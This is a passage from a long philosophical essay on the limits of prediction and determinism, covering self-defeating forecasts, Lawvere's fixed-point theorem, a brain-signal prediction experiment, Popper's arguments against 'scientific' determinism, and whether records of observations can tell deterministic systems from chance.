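Perdomo handles such jumps by letting the forecaster choose at random what to announce. Against this device, she can toss a coin to decide between announcing 0.49 and 0.50. Her average forecast is then 0.495 and the device does 1 half the time, so she is nearly right on average. But the device always does 1 after she says 0.49 and never after she says 0.50, so checking the two forecasts separately shows that each is badly wrong. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can learn from the outcomes she observes to pass a chosen range of tests, however abruptly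 people respond. How useful this is depends on which tests are chosen.

He also proves that a forecast can match the results perfectly and still be as uninformative as possible. Suppose a device outputs 1 with whatever probability is announced, so that f(p) = p. Every announcement is then correct. A forecaster who always announces 1/2 is right about the odds but gives no help in guessing the next output, although she could have made it certain by announcing a probability of 1. An observer who saw only the forecasts and the results would have no reason to suspect that the forecasts were producing the results.

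### The swap without a fixed point

If the outcome changes smoothly in response to the announced prediction, there is always some prediction that will still come true after it is announced. But if there are only two possible outcomes and announcing either one brings about the other, no announced prediction can come true. The same kind of reversal produces the contradiction in the halting proof and in Wolpert's theorem about a device's own conclusion.

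| | The swap | What would have to survive the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Contrarian device | 0 and 1 | The printed prediction |
| Halting proof | "Halts" and "never halts" | H's answer about Q running on its own text |
| Wolpert's theorem | Yes and no | The device's own answer |

F. William Lawvere stated the general pattern in 1969, in the language of category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates it with ordinary sets and functions. Take any collection of things that answer questions, such as programs, and name each question after one member of the collection. Write a(t, s) for the answer that member t gives to question s. Let σ be a rule that turns every possible answer into a different one. Now define a new list of answers by

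g(t) = σ(a(t, t)).

No member of the collection gives this list. If some member t₀ did, its answer to the question named after it would satisfy

a(t₀, t₀) = g(t₀) = σ(a(t₀, t₀)),

and σ would have left that answer unchanged, which it never does. When the members are programs and the answers are 0 and 1, this is the argument about the lamp whose law no program computes. The answers could also be the ten digits, with σ turning each digit i into 9 − i.

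The contrarian device is the smallest case, with one predictor and one question. Someone has built it to reverse the prediction, so no theorem is needed to connect the two. Lawvere's construction makes the connection without such a device, by having each predictor in a collection answer the question named after it and reversing those answers to form a new list. Yanofsky shows that the new list only needs to differ from each predictor's list in at least one place, and he asks whether self-reference plays any real role. A universe could therefore defeat a collection of predictors without asking any of them about itself, as long as each one meets at least one device that reverses its answer. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) uses Lawvere's theorem to argue for limits on measurement.

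The theorem also works in the other direction. If the members between them give every possible list of answers, any rule for changing answers must leave at least one answer alone. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) covers both directions and includes Kleene's recursion theorem among the applications. By Kleene's theorem, any computable procedure that rewrites the texts of programs leaves the behavior of at least one program unchanged. This gives another proof that the halting problem has no solution. If a program could always tell which programs halt, one could write a procedure that replaced every program that halts with one that runs forever, and vice versa. No program would then behave as before, which contradicts Kleene's theorem.

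### Cancelling a predicted movement

A person who hears a prediction and wants to falsify it also needs time to do so. Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues measured how much time people need in an experiment published in 2016, which they called a duel between a person and a computer. The experiment relied on the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage over the brain's motor areas that can begin more than a second before someone moves voluntarily. Electrodes on the scalp can detect it.

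Ten people sat in front of a screen, each with one foot beside a pedal. Each trial began with a green light, and after two seconds they could press the pedal whenever they liked. They won a point if they pressed while the light was green and lost one if they pressed after it turned red. In the first stage, the light turned red at random times, and a computer used recordings of their brain activity to learn what it looked like before a press. In the second stage, without the participants' knowledge, the computer turned the light red whenever it detected a coming movement. Before the third stage, the experimenters told them that the computer was being used to predict their movements and asked them to be unpredictable.

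| How the trial ended | Random lights | Computer predicting | Computer predicting, participants told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5% | 31.9% | 30.8% |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2% | 19.5% | 22.8% |
| Began to move, then stopped | 2.2% | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| Red light, no movement | 30.1% | 33.5% | 30.0% |

Knowing about the computer didn't help. The participants escaped prediction about as often as before, and their readiness potentials had the same shape.

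People hardly ever moved if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before their calf muscle would have become active. If it came on later than that, they could not help starting to move, though they could often stop before the pedal went down. In most of the trials in which they pressed the pedal despite the red light, the light had come on after the muscle became active.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret, because the computer may have raised a false alarm when nobody was about to move. Two checks suggest that at least some of these trials were real cancellations. In 40% of the trials in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before a movement that went ahead. When the light did turn red, predictions that early were almost never followed by a press. The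 second check used a different brain signal that accompanies preparation to move. A classifier trained on this signal was right 58.9% of the time for the red lights with no movement, compared with 50.5% for the random lights of the first stage and 50% for guessing.

The red light in effect serves as a prediction that the person is about to move, and the person has been instructed to make that prediction false. Until about 200 milliseconds before the movement, the person can act as a contrarian device by staying still, so the prediction makes itself false. After that, the person will start to move whatever the light does. Their response, like Jupiter's, no longer depends on the prediction, so the prediction comes true.

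The computer was far from an ideal predictor, since it missed nearly a third of the trials. The red light was also a cause of the cancellations, so the experiment does not show that the movements were undetermined until the last moment.

The figure of 200 milliseconds is also approximate. *Probing for Intentions* reports an estimate of about 130 milliseconds, which Matsuhashi and Hallett obtained by a different method. In the review *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, Schultze-Kraft's group expects the point of no return to vary from trial to trial and warns that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether it has passed. A forecaster who waited to announce a prediction until the person could no longer act against it could not be sure that point had been reached.

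## Did Popper refute determinism?

Karl Popper argued that limits on prediction refute determinism, or at least the kind that claims the support of science. He first made the case in a talk on 15 November 1948 and expanded it in *Indeterminism in quantum physics and in classical physics* (1950). He claimed that Newton's physics leaves the future open, contrary to the usual view, then and now, that it is deterministic and that only quantum mechanics brought chance into the world. He presented the argument at Princeton in 1950, with Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr in the audience. Later in the 1950s he wrote a much longer version, *The Open Universe*, published in 1982.

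### Three kinds of determinism

Popper distinguished religious, "scientific" and metaphysical determinism. According to religious determinism, the future is fixed because God knows it or has decreed it. "Scientific" determinism replaces God with nature and God's decrees with natural laws. Since people can discover natural laws, it implies that they could in principle use them to predict everything. Metaphysical determinism is only the view that the future is as fixed as the past, whether or not anyone could predict it. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, compared this to a film in which we see only the present frame, but the later ones are already on the reel.

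"Scientific" determinism is the view that someone could deduce every event in advance from true laws and earlier events. It implies metaphysical determinism, the view that the future is fixed, but not the reverse. Refuting "scientific" determinism therefore does not refute metaphysical determinism, and Popper argued against each separately.

The "scientific" determinism that Popper attacked requires that the future be predictable from within the world. Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, explains why. On Popper's reading, Laplace's demon is a superhuman scientist, not a god, and all its knowledge of the future comes from science. Popper concluded that the demon may outperform human scientists but may not do the kinds of things that no scientist could do. Scientists measure with limited precision, so the demon's data may be as precise as anyone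 likes but never perfect. Scientists are also part of the physical world, so the demon must be too. Otherwise, Popper thought, nobody could test scientific determinism.

In 1950 Popper therefore replaced Laplace's demon with a machine. "Scientific" determinism then becomes the claim that, for every well-defined prediction task, someone could build a machine that carries it out. A task specifies a system well enough shielded from outside influences, a future moment and a degree of precision.

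*The Open Universe* gives two definitions of scientific determinism that don't mention machines. On the weaker one, the state of any closed physical system at any future time can be predicted to any specified degree of precision, even from within the system. The prediction must follow from theories and data, and it must be possible to calculate how precise the data need to be. The stronger definition adds that, for any given state, one can predict whether the system will ever be in it.

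### Accountability

Popper's principle of accountability requires scientists to calculate beforehand how precise their data must be for a prediction. Without this requirement, an astronomer who wrongly predicts an eclipse could always blame her data. If she has done this calculation and obtained data that precise, a failed forecast counts against her theory.

The ball on the rounded hill, whose equation of motion is r″ = r, passes this test. If the ball starts at rest and the predictor misjudges its starting position by δ₀, her error after t seconds is δ₀ cosh t, where cosh t is roughly half of e^t. To predict the ball's position after 10 seconds to within 0.01 of a unit, she needs

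δ₀ ≤ 0.01 / cosh 10 ≈ 0.0000009.

A forecaster can work out how precise her measurements must be before she makes them. This is true for many chaotic systems too, because a forecast for a fixed date needs a finite number of digits, and anyone can calculate that number even if nobody could measure that many digits. Maynard Smith thinks Popper was right to call the question of precision unanswerable, because tiny differences at the start can lead to enormous differences later. He is right if nobody specifies a date, but once someone does, the forecaster can calculate the precision she needs, even if the growth of those differences makes it very high.

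Newtonian gravity is a better case for Popper. The pull between two point masses grows without limit as they approach each other, so the precision the predictor needs depends on how closely they will pass. She can't know that until she has data. She could measure roughly, calculate, and then measure more finely if the bodies turn out to pass close by. Except in special cases, such as an exact collision, this procedure eventually gives her a good enough forecast. But Popper's principle requires her to state the necessary precision at the outset, which she couldn't have done. She can predict correctly without meeting this requirement, which suggests that the principle is stricter than prediction requires.

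Some later results support Popper more directly. No precision is enough to predict a ball at rest on top of Norton's dome, or to forecast the nested swirls studied by Hou, Qin and their colleagues beyond a certain moment. But in both cases the laws allow several futures from one state, so determinism fails along with accountability.

According to Baczyński, the physicist Mendel Sachs objected that human limitations prevent physics from ever satisfying the principle, so it should not be part of a definition of determinism. Baczyński replies that Popper adopted it to stop people from rescuing a theory with excuses. That is a good reason to require it of a theory being tested, but it gives us no reason to think that a world in which scientists can't meet the requirement has an open future.

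### Hadamard's surfaces

Popper's next argument uses a theorem that Jacques Hadamard proved in 1898. It concerns a point gliding without friction over a surface that curves like a saddle everywhere and opens out into several endless funnels. Some paths stay in the middle forever, and others run off down a funnel. Hadamard proved that if one direction from a given starting position keeps the point in the middle, there are directions arbitrarily close to it that send the point to infinity. A predictor who knows exactly where the point starts, but can measure its direction only with finite precision, therefore cannot establish that it will stay in the middle.

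The system that multiplies a number by ten and drops the digit before the decimal point behaves similarly. Suppose someone asks whether the first decimal digit will ever be a 7. A predictor who has measured 0.412 can't say, because the later digits may or may not include a 7. Even a billion measured digits without a 7 wouldn't settle the question. If she finds a 7, the answer is yes. Likewise, a finite measurement can show that Hadamard's point will escape but not that it will stay.

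Popper applied this to the stability of the solar system, which Laplace had studied, and concluded that no finite precision could establish that a system of many planets will hold together forever. In 2009 Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated 2,501 futures of the solar system over five billion years, with Mercury's starting positions all within about a metre of each other. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit stretched enough for it to hit Venus or the Sun. Because these simulations stop at a fixed date, they illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions and not Hadamard's stricter result, but they show that even tiny errors of measurement can leave the question open.

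Hadamard's theorem refutes only the stronger kind of "scientific" determinism, because it concerns what happens over unlimited time. Cristopher Moore's 1990 example of a particle moving between mirrors goes further. Hadamard's predictor fails because her data are imprecise, but a computer can fail to predict what Moore's particle will do over unlimited time even from exact data.

| System | Can one predict its state at a given time? | Can one predict whether it will ever reach a given region? |
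|---|---|---|
| Multiply by ten and drop the first digit | Yes, with enough digits | Finitely many digits can establish "yes" but may never establish "no" |
| Moore's particle | Yes, from exact data | No procedure works in every case, even from exact data |
| Ball at rest on top of Norton's dome | No | No |

The first two systems are deterministic, so a defender of "scientific" determinism could fall back on the weaker definition. Popper meant his remaining arguments to rule out that option.

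### The growth of knowledge

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper argued against historicism, the view that history follows laws that let social scientists predict its large-scale course, as Karl Marx tried to do. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

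The second step rests on what a discovery is. If scientists could say today what theory their successors will discover in a thousand years, they would have the theory today, and it would no longer be a future discovery. Popper had in mind the acceptance of theories that are now unknown or rejected, so merely guessing an idea in advance doesn't count. Anyone who has good grounds to predict that a theory will pass its tests already has good grounds for accepting it.

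Agassi (2022), in *Versions of Determinism*, traces the point to the mathematician Henri Poincaré and gives an example. Marx knew that steam engines become more efficient as they get bigger, and predicted that large firms would drive out small ones until the middle classes disappeared. The forecast failed because he did not foresee some applications of electricity. Soon after his death, companies began to sell electric power, and small businesses could run motors without owning a steam engine.

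The second step is sound, but it doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic. Suppose that in 1900 a woman with a complete description of the world worked out what marks Albert Einstein would put on paper in 1915. She would then know the general theory of relativity. If she told nobody, he could still publish it in 1915, as she had predicted. She can predict other people's discoveries, but not one that will be new to her. If "we" includes every predictor, the claim becomes that nobody can know a thing before anybody knows it, which is true in every universe, including the three cells.

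Later work in computing supports a more interesting version. When a computer finishes a long calculation tomorrow, its owner will learn something she doesn't know today. A faster method might give her the answer now, but the time hierarchy theorem of 1965 shows that some problems have no fast method. The work required therefore limits how much people can learn early, even if the laws and the present state already fix every answer.

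As an argument about history, Popper's argument depends on how strongly new knowledge affects the thing being predicted. The number of 80-year-olds in twenty years' time depends mostly on how many 60-year-olds there are now, so a statistician can forecast it fairly well without foreseeing any medical discovery. In a 1978 article, the philosopher Peter Urbach asked whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. Peter Clark, in *Popper on Determinism* (1995), considers Urbach's criticisms effective.

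### Machines that predict themselves

Popper's main argument is that no predicting machine can fully predict itself. He gave three versions of it in 1950, one of which is about a machine that must describe its own act of describing. Baczyński retells Popper's illustration of a man drawing a plan of the room he is in. The plan is itself in the room, so each line he adds changes the room, and the plan never shows the stroke he is making. Another version is about how much information a machine can hold about itself.

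The remaining version uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose someone asks the machine at noon whether it will be able, at one o'clock, to settle whether the information it then has is consistent. Popper argued that the machine can't settle this at one o'clock and can't predict at noon whether it will.

Rummens and Cuypers reply that the machine need not consider mathematical questions at all. A better machine could answer each one with an error message and easily predict that it would. They find the 1950 arguments interesting but not fully convincing, and think Popper himself seems to admit this. Takács thinks the logical argument is the decisive one, in the version Gijsbers based on the halting problem. That version is harder to avoid because its question is about a lamp, not mathematics, but it covers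 only questions with no deadline.

*The Open Universe* puts more weight on an argument about two identical machines. In outline it goes like this:

1. Suppose a machine can carry out any prediction task if it has the laws and the data. It takes some time to calculate and print each answer.
2. Build a second machine exactly like the first. Two such machines in the same state and with the same input do the same things at the same times, so predicting its twin is as hard for a machine as predicting itself.
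3. At noon, give both machines the same task, which is to predict what the other will print.
4. The machines stay in step. If one finishes printing at one o'clock, so does the other.
5. Each machine therefore completes its description of the other's output only when that output is complete, which is too late for a prediction.

The argument assumes that a machine can find out what it will print only by going through the whole calculation, but there is sometimes a quicker way. For example, a computer programmed to print 0 whenever a problem takes more than a minute may be able to work out in a second that it will print 0. So the argument doesn't rule out all self-prediction. But Popper needs only the weaker conclusion that a machine can't predict everything about itself, and the theorems of Breuer and Wolpert have since established that without any assumption about timing.

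Popper then extends the argument from the machine to its surroundings. The machine gives off heat, moves paper and influences the people who read its output. If it can't foresee its own states, it can't foresee all of these effects. Popper wrote that complete prediction would need a "one-way membrane" that let information in and no influence out, and no such thing can exist. He called the influence of a prediction on the thing predicted the Oedipus effect, after the prophecy that led Oedipus to kill his father. A prediction has a negligible effect on Jupiter, but "scientific" determinism covers every event, so a single system that magnifies small disturbances, or a single contrarian device, is enough for his argument. Scriven's 1965 argument was a successor to this one.

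The self-prediction argument doesn't refute determinism under the 1950 definition, which requires only that for each prediction task someone could build a machine that succeeds at it. That could be true even if every machine failed at some task. For example, machine B might predict the output that A couldn't, C might predict B's, and so on. Agassi objects, in defence of Popper, that two predictors together make one predictor, and so does a whole community of them. Wolpert makes the same point with his result about a team of demons. But this shows only that no team can predict everything, and the definition doesn't require one that can.

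"Scientific" determinism, as *The Open Universe* defines it, is false, and it would be false even if Newton's physics were exactly true. The definitions require that the state of a whole closed system be predictable from within, and that state includes every predictor in the system. By Breuer's theorem, the predictors can't distinguish all such states, however many predictors there are, unless the laws rule out states that differ only outside the predictors.

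### What the refutation leaves standing

In *A Primer on Determinism* (1986), John Earman objects that Popper conflates determinism with predictability. Determinism depends on whether the laws allow more than one future, which is a separate question from what a machine can find out. The universe of three cells shows how different the answers to these two questions can be.

Popper distinguished determinism from predictability. He named metaphysical determinism separately and never claimed that the failure of prediction disproved it. But his definition becomes misleading when he turns to Newton's physics, which he calls only "prima facie" deterministic. Takács reads him as arguing that the failure of self-prediction suggests that the universe as a whole is undetermined. That doesn't follow, because a contrarian device can defeat a predictor even in a fully deterministic universe.

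Popper made another point, which the objection doesn't affect. He compared scientific theories to nets that people make to catch the world. A net can have a regular mesh even if the world doesn't, so the deterministic form of Newton's equations doesn't prove that the world is deterministic. He was right, and so the success of a deterministic theory is only evidence for determinism, not proof. Likewise, the success of a theory that involves chance doesn't prove that the world is undetermined.

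Agassi, who studied with Popper, makes a different objection. Popper held that a scientific theory must be consistent and must conflict with some conceivable observation. He claimed to have made determinism scientific by strengthening it, and then to have refuted it. But he showed only that the strengthened version is inconsistent, and therefore impossible, so by his own standard it was never scientific.

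Agassi also points out that one can strengthen a vague doctrine in more than one way. "Everyone has a soul mate" is untestable, but "everyone is married to their soul mate" is testable and false, and its falsity doesn't refute the first claim. Ancient atomism gave rise to several scientific theories in turn. Determinism has other testable versions. Newton's laws of motion alone don't specify what forces there are. If someone adds the law of gravity and a list of the other forces, and claims that the list is complete, the result is a deterministic theory that observation could refute, and it doesn't involve a machine that predicts itself.

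An example from astronomy supports Agassi here. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, by what we now know to be about 43 seconds of arc per century. That discrepancy was evidence against a testable deterministic theory, whether or not astronomers could predict their own predictions. General relativity, which explains the discrepancy, also has deterministic equations. Popper's argument therefore eliminates one version of determinism, and other versions must be judged by the usual tests.

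### The case against a fixed future

Popper conceded that metaphysical determinism is irrefutable, since any event, however surprising, might have been fixed in advance. He therefore offered reasons for rejecting it, which he admitted were not conclusive.

His first reason is that metaphysical determinism loses its main support once "scientific" determinism is gone. People had believed in a fixed future largely because physics seemed able to predict it. This argument has some force against people who reasoned that way, but less against someone who believes in a fixed future because the equations of the best theories have unique solutions, since that reason never involved a predictor inside the world.

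The second is that a fixed future would make human creativity an illusion. In a 1965 lecture, Popper imagined a deaf physicist who has never heard any music. If the physical world were a closed deterministic system, the physicist could write down Mozart's symphonies by studying Mozart's body and working out where his pen would go. He could even write the symphonies Mozart would have composed if he had eaten lamb instead of chicken. Popper called such a world "the nightmare of the physical determinist" (quoted in Clark's *Popper on Determinism*). The feat is absurd as a practical proposal, but even if the physicist managed it, he would be copying music that Mozart's brain still had to work out. Popper saw that an undetermined world has a difficulty too. Frederick (2010), in *Popper and Free Will*, quotes his demand for an account of how people act "deliberately and rationally" and not merely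 unpredictably, and argues that Popper's own account still leaves free decisions looking like chance.

A related argument comes from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain fully determined his thoughts, he had no reason to think them true. Popper reworked this into the claim that if "scientific" determinism were true, nobody could know it on rational grounds. Agassi reports a similar argument by the physicist Alfred Landé and calls it the last word against determinism. If determinism is true, the laws of physics fix every mark a writer makes, and Landé thought it would be a miracle if the marks also obeyed the rules of grammar. Similarly, the equations x + y = 5 and x − y = 1 already fix x = 3 and y = 2, so a third equation chosen at random will almost certainly conflict with them.

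The comparison fails if the third equation isn't chosen at random. The equation 2x + y = 8 agrees with the other two because it follows from them. A pocket calculator obeys both the laws of physics and the rules of arithmetic because engineers arranged its parts so that following the first would produce the second. Evolution, upbringing and schooling could do the same for a brain. Haldane withdrew his argument in 1954 after thinking about computers.

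Popper's argument from time comes from his conversations at Princeton with Einstein, whom he called "Parmenides" after the Greek philosopher who held that change is unreal. If the world is a film whose frames all exist together, change must be an illusion that arises as the frames enter someone's awareness one after another. Popper replied that frames entering awareness one after another would itself be a change, so change is real and the film is a false picture.

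Someone who accepts the film can answer that nothing enters anything. The frame for noon contains a person experiencing noon, the frame for one o'clock contains the same person remembering it, and no further process is needed. In any case, the argument is about whether the future exists, not whether the present determines it. A film could show a world without laws, in which every flash of a lamp exists on the reel even though no flash determines another. Popper's term "metaphysical determinism" covers both ideas, and refuting one would not refute the other.

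### Propensities

Popper also proposed that probabilities are real features of the world, like forces, and called them propensities. If someone tosses a fair coin onto a hard, level floor, the situation has a propensity of 0.5 to produce heads. Frederick stresses that the propensity belongs to the whole situation and not to the coin alone. The same coin has a smaller propensity to show heads if it falls on mud, where it may stick on its edge. Propensities also change as events unfold. A student's propensity to graduate increases when she enters university, and again when she sits her final exams.

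Maynard Smith, who at first found this idea idiotic but later accepted it, explains the problem it is meant to solve. A determinist says that the exact position, speed and spin of a tossed coin fix how it lands. Popper asks why the starting conditions of many tosses vary in just the way that gives heads about half the time and in no recognisable order. If the determinist answers that earlier conditions caused this variation, the same question arises about those earlier conditions, and so on without end. Landé had used the same argument with balls that hit the edge of a blade and fall half to the left and half to the right.

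Mathematicians have a partial answer for the determinist, which goes back to Poincaré and Eberhard Hopf. A coin that starts heads up lands heads if it makes an even number of half-turns and tails if it makes an odd number. If people's tosses vary between about 30 and 50 half-turns, a slight change in the flick of the thumb switches the result, so the speeds that give heads and those that give tails alternate in narrow bands. Almost any smooth spread of speeds then gives close to half heads, so the determinist has no special arrangement of speeds to explain. The share should not be exactly half, and in 2023 František Bartoš and colleagues reported that in 350,757 tosses the coin landed with the same side up as it started 50.8% of the time.

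A determinist still has to explain the smooth spread, and the lack of order in it, from earlier conditions. Popper considers such an explanation a regress, but the determinist can reply that it has to end somewhere, perhaps with the first state of the universe. An explanation by propensities also ends somewhere, because on that view nothing explains why a particular toss came up heads.

Frederick follows a version of the theory in which propensities depend on the total present state of the universe. In a deterministic world, that state would give each outcome a propensity of exactly 0 or 1, so anyone who posits propensities strictly between 0 and 1 already assumes that the future is open. The coin's propensity of 0.5 can't show that total states give rise to such propensities, because it belongs to a kind of toss that occurs in many different total states. A determinist can accept the 0.5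 as a fact about that kind of toss and still hold that each toss has only one possible result. To settle the matter by experiment, someone would have to toss the coin twice in exactly the same total state, which nobody can do.

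## If predictions fail, can anyone tell whether the world is undetermined?

Nobody can toss a coin twice from exactly the same total state, so nobody can find out by direct comparison whether one state allows two futures. People have to judge from records of what happened and from forecasts that came true or didn't. Suppose a forecaster writes in her notebook that a lamp will be on at noon, and at noon it is off. The notebook would look the same under any of five explanations. Her data may have been too rough, or her law may have been wrong. She may have run out of time for the calculation and guessed. The lamp may contain a device that read the notebook and did the opposite. Or perhaps nothing that happened before noon fixed whether the lamp would be on.

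### Any record fits some rule

Suppose the lamp is on (1) or off (0) at each tick, and the first twenty ticks give

0 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0.

Any finite record of the lamp could have come from a deterministic rule that stores the record as a list and shows the nth entry at tick n. So no finite record can prove that the lamp follows no rule. Bertrand Russell applied this argument to the whole universe in *On the Notion of Cause* (1912). Some function of time always fits the universe's history, so if formulas of any complexity count as laws, "no information is conveyed" by calling the universe deterministic.

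More than one rule also fits any given record. If "on at every even tick" fits the facts so far, so does "on at every even tick up to the millionth, and at every odd tick after that". Russell thought that scientists choose the simplest formula that fits the facts. When it fails, they choose the simplest one that still fits, with "no sense that an axiom has been falsified".

He suggested banning time from the formulas as a partial remedy. The laws of mechanics give a body's acceleration from the arrangement of things, whatever the date. If the lamp's state is just 0 or 1, a rule that ignores the date must follow every 0 with the same value. In the record above, the 0 at the first tick is followed by a 1, but the 0 at the sixth tick is followed by another 0, so no such rule fits the record.

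But a determinist can reply that the lamp has hidden parts, perhaps a tape that carries all its future flashes and moves along one place at each tick. The rule "show the next mark on the tape" does not refer to the time. Russell did not know whether his remedy was enough.

### "All-and-some" statements

The philosopher John Watkins argued in *Between Analytic and Empirical* that observations can neither prove nor refute determinism because of its logical form. "Every event falls under some deterministic law" is what he calls an "all-and-some" statement, one of the form "for every x there is some y". No finite number of observations can prove it, because it covers every event, and none can refute it, because a law that nobody has found may still exist.

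His main example, taken from Carl Hempel, is the claim that every substance dissolves in some solvent. A chemist who dissolves sugar in water has found one instance in its favour. A chemist who fails to dissolve gold in nitric acid, and then in hydrochloric acid, has found nothing against it, and a mixture of the two acids does dissolve gold. Bennett (1963), in *The Status of Determinism*, similarly explains why Kant's determinist principle can be neither proved nor disproved. The future may be endless, so an exception may always lie ahead, and an event that people have long failed to explain may still have an explanation.

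Watkins compares determinism to the belief that a house is haunted. Someone who hears rustling at night takes it as confirmation, but a quiet night doesn't refute the belief, because ghosts are often invisible. Likewise, each law scientists discover seems to confirm determinism, but an irregular event doesn't refute it, because the event may follow a law nobody has noticed.

Popper also thought that the claim of a fixed future was irrefutable, but Watkins denies that such claims are empty. "Every substance has a solvent" is compatible with the fact that nobody has yet dissolved gold, but it conflicts with the hypothesis that gold is insoluble, which is testable because a single solvent would refute it. Similarly, determinism conflicts with the hypothesis that nothing fixes when a particular atom will decay. If a theory that includes this hypothesis does well in many tests, physicists have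 a reason to reject determinism, but not a proof that it is false.

### What simplicity rescues

A determinist can answer Russell by requiring laws to be simple, or to predict new cases. The Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists active between the world wars, defined determinism as calculability. Placek (2014), in *Vienna circle on determinism*, argues that they did so partly to escape arguments like Russell's, which make determinism trivially true, and partly because they tied meaning to testability.

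A simple rule that fits a record is evidence against chance, because few records have one. Suppose every rule is a computer program written in some fixed language as a string of 0s and 1s. There are fewer than 2⁸⁰ programs shorter than 80 digits, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records of 100 flashes. So at most one record in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, comes from such a program. Someone who finds a rule shorter than 80 digits that fits 100 flashes has good evidence that the flashes are not coin tosses. A list of the 100 flashes gives no such evidence, because every record can be listed.

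Prediction provides a similar test. The list of past flashes implies nothing about the next one. If somebody writes down a rule beforehand, the chance that it gets the next twenty flashes right by luck is again about one in a million.

Requiring simplicity also makes some versions of determinism refutable. One such version is that some program shorter than 20 digits produces the lamp's flashes, taking at most a thousandth of a second for each. There are about a million such programs, and a computer could try them all on a record of 100 flashes in about 29 hours. If none fits, the claim is false. Watkins notes that one can always make an "all-and-some" statement testable by specifying more closely what the "some" may be.

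So the reply works for particular laws and for claims about particular kinds of law, but not for the claim that there is some law or other. Even when every short program has failed, a determinist can keep looking for a longer one or for another hidden part, whatever the record contains.

### Coin tosses from a doubling rule

Even a simple, known law can produce records that look exactly like chance. The standard example is the doubling map. The state is a number x between 0 and 1, and at each tick x becomes 2x, with the whole part dropped. The observer can't see x. She sees only whether it is below 1/2, and writes 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. From 0.637 the system runs like this:

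| Tick | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.637 | 0.274 | 0.548 | 0.096 | 0.192 | 0.384 | 0.768 | 0.536 |
| Record | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The record is the starting number written in binary, where the places after the point stand for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Here 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/128 + 1/256 is about 0.637. This works for any starting number because doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, and the first digit after the point shows whether the number is below 1/2. The map is the binary version of the system that multiplies by ten and drops the digit before the point.

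Now suppose that every starting number is equally likely. The record begins 101 for starting numbers from 0.625 up to 0.75, which make up an eighth of the line, so the probability of that opening is 1/8. Any given sequence of n digits comes first with probability 1/2ⁿ, the same as for n tosses of a fair coin. This holds for every n, so no test of the record can favour one explanation over the other, even with unlimited computing power.

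The observer can learn only about the past from the record. After twenty flashes she knows the starting number to within a millionth, but the present value of x could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each flash reveals one more digit of the starting number, and the next digit is independent of all those before it.

This example moves chance into the choice of the starting number, which has infinitely many digits. In *The Transcendental Character of Determinism*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes (1993) points out that a start of 2/3 goes to 1/3 and back again forever, so its record is 101010 and so on. But a number picked at random from the whole line has probability zero of being such a regular start. The law gives no reason for the start to be random. Someone who believes in chance may feel that the coin has just been tossed infinitely many times in advance.

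In Suppes's example, two equal stars orbit each other in ellipses under Newtonian gravity. A third body, too light to disturb them, moves up and down along the line through their centre of mass at right angles to the orbits. The time between one crossing of the orbital plane and the next is counted in whole units. K. Sitnikov and V. M. Alekseev proved in the 1960s that, if the ellipses are not too elongated, there is a number such that any infinite sequence of whole numbers at or above it is the sequence of gaps for some starting state. If one of these whole numbers stands for heads and another for tails, some starting state will therefore produce any given series of coin tosses. Suppes adds that another starting state would spell out the books of the Library of Congress letter by letter.

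### Deterministic twins and random twins

Two theories are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to everything a given observer can record. Charlotte Werndl (2009), in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, found that this equivalence between a deterministic theory and a theory with chance is surprisingly common.

Every random process can be matched by a deterministic system that produces the same observations with the same probabilities. Each state of that system is a complete history of the process, past and future. At each tick, the law shifts the history by one place, and the observer sees only the present entry. This is the lamp's hidden tape again, with the tapes given the same probabilities as the histories. Werndl calls the construction a "cheat" because the system's states already contain the future.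 But the system still exists, so no record of observations could rule out determinism of this kind.

Many deterministic systems look random to an observer who can distinguish only finitely many readings. Werndl proved this for any system in which no region with probability strictly between 0 and 1 ever returns exactly onto itself. No matter how the observer groups the states into readings, at least one reading leaves the next uncertain.

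This result covers some very orderly systems. One is a point that moves around a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, about 0.414. Two points that start close together stay equally close forever, so the motion isn't chaotic. If an observer sees only which half of the circle the point is in, one reading isn't enough to predict the next, but she can do much better by using the whole record. Each reading narrows down where the point started, and so where it is now, because the motion doesn't stretch errors. With a long enough record, she will be right almost every time. With the doubling map, the whole record gives her no advantage over guessing, so that map imitates chance much better.

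Before the 1960s, mathematicians generally thought that no realistic mechanical system could behave exactly like a series of fair coin tosses. They then found several that can, including a ball on a billiard table with rounded obstacles, if one observes it in a suitable way. The simplest is the baker's system, named after the way a baker handles dough. It stretches a square to twice its length and half its height, cuts it in the middle, and puts the right half on top of the left. The horizontal position follows the doubling map, and the vertical position stores the digits that the map would have dropped, so the motion can also be reversed. A particle that bounces between suitable mirrors and keeps returning to the same square would move this way. If an observer records only whether it returns to the left or the right half, the results have exactly the same statistics as tosses of a fair coin.

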